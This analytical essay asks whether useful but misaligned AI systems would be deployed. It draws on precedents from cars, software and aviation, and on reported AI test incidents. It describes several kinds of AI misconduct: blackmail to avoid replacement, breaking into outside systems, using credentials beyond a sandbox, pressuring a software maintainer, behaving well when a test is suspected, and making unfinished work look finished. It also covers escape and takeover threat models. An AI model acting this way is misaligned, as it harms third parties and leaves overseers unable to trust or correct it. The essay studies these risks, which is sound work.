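A developer that discovers misconduct in a test can still change the model or decide not to release it. In May 2025, on the day it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in 84% of runs of one scenario, in which the engineer was about to replace it with another model. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and it said that such behaviour was rare and difficult to provoke. The release was defensible on those grounds, but it also shows that a developer can respond to an alarming result by disclosing it rather than delaying the release.

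Two tests in July 2026 had consequences outside the laboratory. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how OpenAI would score them. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

In the second case, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in October that no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

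Both companies released new models within about four months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models followed about a week later.

Anthropic had evidence that its models had improved. It put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for testing software, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's report on the release. The rate had already fallen to 3.3% with Opus 5.5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

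That is a large improvement, but companies run agents in large numbers. If a company's agents met 100 situations like those in the test, Mythos 5 would overstep about 39 times and Mythos 5.2 about three times. Mythos 5.2 would have only about a 4% chance of never overstepping. Such situations should be much less common in real tasks, since Anthropic built the test around them.

The improvement might also be smaller in real use than in tests, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently at work. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that in 96% of cases in one of its alignment tests, an early version had considered whether it was being tested. But when the institute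 replayed the July incident with Mythos 5 and told it that the target was a real person, the model attacked just as often, so believing that something is real doesn't always change a model's behaviour.

### How governments responded

Officials responded more slowly than the companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, began an inquiry in the summer of 2026. It confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models.

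On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The European Commission was planning to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on the 4th.

All three actions were at an early stage in December 2026. California had suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but OpenAI had no such permit for the state to suspend. The Commission, however, has been able since August to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is uncertain whether those powers cover the July incidents, because some lawyers think the law's research exemption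 applies to tests like these.

### Were the releases justified?

Known misconduct does not appear to have stopped releases in these cases. Every developer either kept its product on sale or soon released a successor, and customers, investors and the Pentagon kept buying. But survivorship bias also affects this record, since a model that a company quietly held back would leave no incident to describe.

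At least one company has publicly held back a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, mainly because the model was so good at finding security holes that criminals could have done great damage with it. Anthropic was therefore willing to give up sales over the risk that people would misuse the model's abilities, rather than over misconduct by the model itself.

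The other reading is that developers corrected the misconduct fast enough to justify carrying on. This is fairly convincing for Bing and GPT-4o, which did limited harm and which millions of people found useful, and whose makers responded within days. It is less convincing for Grok, whose maker had to apologise for the same kind of failure twice in two months because it fixed the chatbot's instructions but not its process for checking them.

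The agents are harder to judge. They break fewer rules than they did, both in Anthropic's sandbox and in the independent customer service tests, and the companies disclosed results that embarrassed them. Delaying Mythos 5.2 would also have left customers with a less safe model, if it really oversteps a twelfth as often as Mythos 5. This is a good argument for releasing the successor to a badly behaved model that people are already using, but not for having released the first one.

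Speed is also the wrong standard for judging harm to people who never agreed to take part. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer and gained nothing from the evaluation. OpenAI's later improvements may prevent another attack, but they can't make the first one fair to Hugging Face.

Evidence from ordinary use is missing. Waymo reports its crashes per million miles, and independent researchers can compare them with human drivers'. Anthropic's best evidence of improvement comes from a test, and its newest model often treats situations as possible tests. Redwood's author had found the system cards of earlier models too flattering. A count of unauthorised actions per million real tasks, checked by someone outside the company, would be much better evidence that the corrections had worked.

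## How far the precedents apply to misaligned AI

Until somebody publishes such a count, predictions about misaligned AI have to rest partly on precedent. Most of the precedents are products that broke, such as cars with punctures and programs that crashed. People might not treat a system that works well towards the wrong end in the same way. The argument that they would has five steps:

1. People have widely deployed useful products that they knew would sometimes fail.
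2. They did so because those who decided expected to gain more than they themselves would lose.
3. Some misaligned AI systems will offer the same bargain, or will appear to.
4. People will decide about those systems in roughly the way they decided about earlier products.
5. So people will deploy some useful but misaligned AI systems.

The cases of cars, Windows and chatbots establish step 1, provided it doesn't mean that people always accept flawed products, since failures did stop several technologies. Step 2 is roughly true of individual buyers. It omits lock-in, lobbying and fear of competitors, but including them doesn't weaken the conclusion, because all three led people to deploy more than they would have if they had simply weighed gains against losses.

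The argument could more easily fail at step 3 or step 4. Step 3 fails if misalignment makes a system plainly useless, or if the people deciding would lose more than any benefit could make up for. Step 4 fails if people are much warier of AI than they were of cars, or if governments demand proof of safety in advance, as they do for new drugs.

Step 5 is a more limited claim than it seems. A weak version is already true, because companies have released agents that they knew would sometimes overstep their permissions. Step 5 also doesn't imply that much harm follows, since a society could deploy many slightly misaligned systems and correct them all.

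Misaligned AI could be far more dangerous than a buggy spreadsheet, but that alone doesn't make the precedents irrelevant. Danger keeps a product off the market only if the people deciding whether to deploy it can see the danger and care enough about the loss. Otherwise they deploy the product anyway, and the greater danger makes the result worse. So each difference between a bug and misalignment raises two questions: whether it makes deployment less likely, and whether it makes the harm after deployment worse.

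### Doing the wrong job well

A bug usually makes a program worse at its job, whereas a misaligned system can do well on everything its developers measure and still pursue another goal. *AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software* gives the example of an AI that learns to operate a vacuum cleaner. Its developers want clean floors, but it learns to get as much dirt as possible into its bag. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in the training rooms, but in a real house the machine knocks over potted plants and vacuums up the soil.

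The developers can correct this by putting potted plants in the training rooms. The essay's remaining concern is how they would know they had left nothing else out. An omission hardly matters with a vacuum cleaner, because the owner will see the soil and complain. It matters more when the damage is hidden or takes years to appear.

Ordinary software can also do the wrong job well. The healthcare program that predicted how much patients' care would cost instead of how sick they were had no bug in the usual sense, and it was already in use when researchers found the problem. So there is some precedent for deploying a competent system with the wrong goal, though not for one that makes its own plans.

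The economist Robin Hanson, in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), thinks that organisations already know how to deal with competent agents who want the wrong things, because they employ people. A manager whose employer can't see exactly what he is doing can take something extra for himself, which economists call an agency rent, and employers use incentives to limit it. Some people fear that these rents would grow as AI became more intelligent than its owners, but Hanson replies that economic research so far doesn't support this. That research is about people managing other people, whose abilities differ much less than a person's and a superhuman machine's might, so the lack of support is only weak evidence against the fear.

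A competent misaligned AI system is more likely to be deployed than an incompetent one, because buyers want competence. Competence also makes the harm from misalignment worse, especially when buyers give the system more power.

### Harm that grows

An AI system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it, and might become harder to stop each time it succeeded. A crashed plane does not act to cause more crashes. Carlsmith makes a similar point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He thinks an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory is a better comparison for such an AI than a plane or a rocket.

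Selling first and fixing later is reasonable for billing errors but terrible for problems that spread, because a delay in finding those does far more damage. If a billing error loses a company $1,000 a day, finding it after 20 days instead of ten doubles the loss from $10,000 to $20,000. If the daily loss starts at $1,000 and doubles every day, the same delay raises the total from about $1 million to about $1 billion.

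Computer worms such as Code Red spread from computer to computer for a while before people got them under control, partly because a worm can't find a new way in when somebody closes the old one. Carlsmith expects some misbehaving AI systems to be just as easy to deal with. For example, a laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down. But if the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, getting rid of it could be very hard.

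Hanson doubts that one failure would spread so far. He expects many organisations to run many AIs of similar ability, so the worst failures would resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from a firm's owners. These are bad for the people involved but don't usually threaten the rest of the world. He also argues that anyone planning to seize other people's property has to fear becoming the next target. This is a decent reason to expect a single rogue system to lose, but a weaker one if many systems share a fault, as copies of one model would. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, crashed millions of machines on the same day.

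The prospect of growing harm should make deployment less likely, since hardly anyone wants to release something they can't stop. This is probably the best reason to doubt step 4. But it deters only people who think such harm is reasonably likely, and if the others deploy, the harm will be worse.

### Looking safe in tests

A capable system that wanted to be deployed would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test, so its developers might learn little from good results about how it would behave once deployed. Carlsmith says very few familiar technologies have this problem, because planes and nuclear plants never try to look safer than they are.

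There are a few precedents, however, for systems that behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test and clean up the exhaust during it. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but it can also happen without anyone intending it. Carlsmith mentions an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was evolving simulated organisms and wanted to delete any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment, and the organisms evolved to stop reproducing there. When he made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, at random, so some passed the test and sped up afterwards.

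Volkswagen's cars could detect emissions tests, and they were on sale for years before researchers measured their exhaust on real roads. A product that can detect a test is more likely to reach the market, and it does more harm there because its users think the tests have shown it to be safe.

### Repairing a model

Programmers can usually find the part of a program that causes a fault and change it. Mozilla used Anthropic's model Mythos to find 271 security holes in its browser, Firefox, and fixed them. According to security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, attackers can never use those holes again.

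Boyd Kane's essay *Beliefs that are true for regular software but false when applied to AI* (2025) warns people not to expect faults in AI to be fixed the way bugs in regular software are. A model has no faulty line of code to correct, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. Its developers have to train it further and then test whether the fault has gone. The further training may remove the fault only in situations like those it covered, and later training for another purpose may bring it back.

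When programmers discussed Kane's essay online, many argued about whether software really becomes more reliable with age. Some suspected survivorship bias, because companies throw out their worst programs. Others said that old programs have had years of real use, during which people fixed the bugs or learned to avoid them. As an example of avoiding a bug, one imagined a note on a receptionist's monitor warning that the program crashes if anyone types an apostrophe in the name field. AI models get less of this benefit because companies replace them often. A new model comes from new training and can have faults that its predecessor didn't have or had less often. In two tests, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles.

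Kane's contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. *AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software* calls AI models impossible to debug, which is too strong. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, its newer models overstep far less often than Mythos 5 did. Patches for ordinary software don't always work either. A company can also withdraw a faulty model from everyone at once, unless people have downloaded it.

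A company that knew it couldn't count on a patch would test for longer before release, which ought to make deployment less likely. But if the company assumes that patches will work as well as they do for other software, it will release the model just as early, and the faults will last longer.

### Failures too rare to observe

Very severe failures have to be very rare for a product to be worth using, and it is hard to show that anything is that rare. Suppose that one failure costs a million times the benefit of a successful use, and that the user's alternative is to do without. By the formula used for translation apps and bookkeeping software, the tolerable failure rate is

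*b* / (*b* + 1,000,000 × *b*)

or about one in a million.

Suppose a tester runs the product *n* times without a failure. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *q*, the tester needs a record so long that this chance is only 5%, and for small values of *q* that means

*n* ≈ 3 / *q*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 4.7 million.

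Hardly any user could gather that much evidence. If the true failure rate is ten in a million, ten times what users should accept, someone who uses the product ten times a day for ten years has about a 69% chance of never seeing it fail. If she never does, she will think it excellent, although on average each use leaves her worse off by nine times the value of a success.

A large market can notice the problem sooner than a single user can. Ten thousand such users would together see about one failure a day, so anyone who collected their reports would soon notice. But this works only if people recognise the failures as failures, someone counts them, and the world can withstand the first few. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns more than $1 trillion of damage. If a successful use is worth $1 and a failure costs $1 trillion, the tolerable rate is one failure in a trillion uses. A catastrophe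 could be the first evidence that the rate was too high, because collecting the three trillion uses needed to test it would take more than eight years at a billion uses a day. The company would have replaced the model many times by then.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble the uses that matter. An agent that would steal only if it controlled a large sum of money will pass three million tests with small sums, just as an honest one would. Kane notes more generally that developers can show an AI is safe on a particular set of tests, but can't be certain that no prompt will ever make it act dangerously.

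Aircraft designers face the same difficulty. Regulators want each kind of failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can run a test for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If an aircraft can fly on either of two pumps, and each fails independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation can be wrong if the designers misunderstand the system, as when Boeing let MCAS rely on a single sensor.

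Developers can't calculate a model's failure rate this way, because they don't assemble the model from parts whose behaviour they understand. They can try a similar calculation for the model and its safeguards together. If an agent misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks and a separate monitor misses one in 100 of those cases, harmful behaviour gets through once in a million tasks. But this calculation assumes that the two systems' errors are independent, and Shi and colleagues found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. If the monitor missed half of the agent's misbehaviour, the rate would be 50 times higher, at one in 20,000 tasks.

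### Would ordinary testing catch it?

Hanson expects companies to catch serious misalignment in the course of business. In his Quillette essay, he says that companies already monitor and test AI in great detail, because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their systems cause. When a system's values are wrong, its maker and customers bear most of the harm, so both have good reason to look for such errors, including in unusual situations. *Linkpost What Are Reasonable AI Fears by Robin Hanson* (2023) quotes the end of the essay, where he considers a single AI that suddenly becomes enormously powerful while its goals change radically. He puts the probability at much less than 1%, partly because he doubts that owners who test and monitor a very profitable AI would fail to notice such a change.

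In another 2023 post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes at length, Hanson described the AI in this scenario as "like most all computer systems today, very well tested". Critics replied by pointing to two of the worst security holes in the internet's history.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that much of the internet used for encryption. The flaw let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords. Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014) says that a German graduate student, who worked on OpenSSL as an unpaid volunteer, introduced the flaw by mistake in 2011. A consultant approved the change. Thousands of large companies used the program, but none of them reviewed the code after its release, and nobody found the flaw until March 2014.

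Log4Shell was a security flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what other programs do. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official American investigation, the developers accepted the feature that caused the flaw in 2013, and an engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw in November 2021. One federal department spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer, partly because nobody had a list of the programs that contained Log4j.

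Hanson has some good answers. His phrase was about whether systems serve their owners' goals in ordinary use, and OpenSSL and Log4j did that very well for years. Volunteers wrote both, whereas rich companies build the leading AI models. Neither program's security flaw led to catastrophe. The Cyber Safety Review Board found, somewhat to its surprise, that attackers had used the Log4j flaw less than many experts predicted. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used the flaw, though it warned that nobody had reliable figures on the attacks.

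The point about volunteers is the weakest of these, because in 2014 IBM researchers found a 19-year-old security hole that had been in every version of Windows since Windows 95. The point about ordinary use is fair, but people who worry about misaligned AI mostly worry about unusual situations, which is where these holes were.

There is a good explanation for the lack of a catastrophe from unreliable software, but it wouldn't apply to misaligned AI. NextDraft's *Hacky Track*, a newsletter from June 2026, quotes the journalist Matteo Wong, who says that most code goes into use without much rigorous testing. He thinks this was more or less fine because few people had the skill to find the holes and exploit them. The fault in Log4j did no harm until somebody who wanted to exploit it knew it was there. A misaligned agent could do harm without an outside attacker, because it would have both the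 fault and the ability to act on it.

Commenters on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also argued about whether companies would notice trouble in their sales figures. One said that nearly every business tracks its revenue in detail and would investigate if unhappy customers left. Another, a programmer, replied that companies struggle to tell which bugs cost them money, that switching is expensive, and that customers often have only a few similar products to choose from. The record supports the programmer's view; CrowdStrike, for example, kept nearly all of its recurring revenue after one of the most conspicuous software failures ever. As the programmer also noted, a very capable misaligned system has no reason to upset customers before it is ready to act.

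Hanson also thinks the change to an economy dominated by AI will probably take about a decade, which he calls plenty of time for standard testing to find problems. A commenter in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, another discussion of his post, objects that he bases this on only three earlier transitions in world history, too few for a confident forecast. The hole in Log4j lasted for eight years, so a decade is also less time than it sounds. But AI now finds such holes much faster than people did, as the Firefox case shows, and it may get better at finding faults in other models too.

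Hanson assigns a low probability to a sudden takeover by one system, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on one. Carlsmith says he focuses less than some other writers on very rapid progress or on one actor dominating the world, and he thinks many uncoordinated systems could together cause a catastrophe. Someone could accept Hanson's case against a sudden takeover and still worry about a catastrophe of this kind.

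Hanson accepts that a failure could sometimes hurt outsiders more than makers and customers. For those cases, he would extend liability law and perhaps require companies to carry insurance. The break-in at Hugging Face is this sort of case. Insurance would help with moderate losses, including those larger than a company could pay by itself. It would help less with the rarest and worst failures, because insurers also need evidence to set a price and couldn't pay for a catastrophe on the scale Carlsmith describes.

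### When trial and error fails

Engineers usually make a product safe by trying it and fixing what goes wrong. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people will probably survive if this method works for AI, so anyone trying to reduce the danger should concentrate on the ways it could fail. The best known are a sudden jump in ability and deliberate deception, but Wentworth thinks more ordinary failures are at least as important.

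Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The programmers stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard looks better, but customers have as many problems as before, and the faults go unfixed because nobody sees them. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, does much the same. People rate a model's behaviour, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This removes faults that the raters notice but can favour the ones they overlook.

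Some of the evidence fits the concern that training on human feedback both encourages faults and hides them, such as the agents in Redwood Research's essay that made unfinished work look finished. But human feedback doesn't hide every fault it encourages. Users' ratings helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days. Developers can also check a model's work against information the raters didn't have. Wentworth calls the method "uniquely terrible", which seems too harsh, although he is right about how it can go wrong.

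Trial and error also fails when nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The generator works perfectly and he publishes the plans, but somebody later realises that the design is easy to turn into a bomb. The AI would have told him if he had asked. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did harm that took decades to show up.

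The history of leaded petrol is less favourable to sellers than Wentworth suggests. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died making the additive in 1924, and the next year public health experts warned that the exhaust would slowly poison people. The United States didn't ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in 2021. Testing alone couldn't have measured the harm quickly, but some people knew what to look for, and companies kept selling leaded petrol while the evidence was incomplete.

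Wentworth considers the objection that his argument proves too much, since organisations hide problems all the time and humanity is still here. He replies that it was hard to wipe out the human species with the abilities people had in the 20th century. If he is right, humanity's survival so far is poor evidence for either side, because it fits both his view and the view that hidden problems usually stay small.

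#### Learning from early failures

Many people expect visible early failures to prompt fixes in time. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute supports a version of this view, because if AI spreads slowly wherever its mistakes are dangerous, people have more time to learn from them. Even Carlsmith thinks efforts to correct misbehaving systems might well be enough to prevent catastrophe.

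Developers can still learn from weaker AI systems first, though they may get only one chance with the most dangerous ones. They can also study a safer version of a problem that is too dangerous to study directly. For example, one team can deliberately give a model a hidden goal and see whether another team can find it.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, considers a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and lets people correct it in situations like those it was trained on. It asks whether careful developers could improve such a system step by step until it accepted correction in every situation. The essay doesn't rule this out, but it says that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

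The Comet, the 737 MAX and Bing's chatbot all improved after they failed. In each case people could see the failure and trace it to the product, and enough of the world was unharmed to fix it. Each aircraft crashed more than once before it was fixed. If an AI system did as much harm as a plane crash and then stopped, people would probably fix it in the same way, and the failure might even make later systems safer.

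Early failures are less useful if later ones look different. Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to be caught less often as they get better at predicting the consequences of their actions, although people could also get better at detecting bad behaviour. Clumsy misconduct would then become rarer whether developers had corrected the models' goals or the models had only become more careful. Anthropic's sandbox results fit either explanation, because the models that overstep less also suspect more often that they are being tested. A company whose incidents fell to zero would have a strong commercial reason to give its agents more access, but it would need evidence beyond their good behaviour to know whether that was safe.
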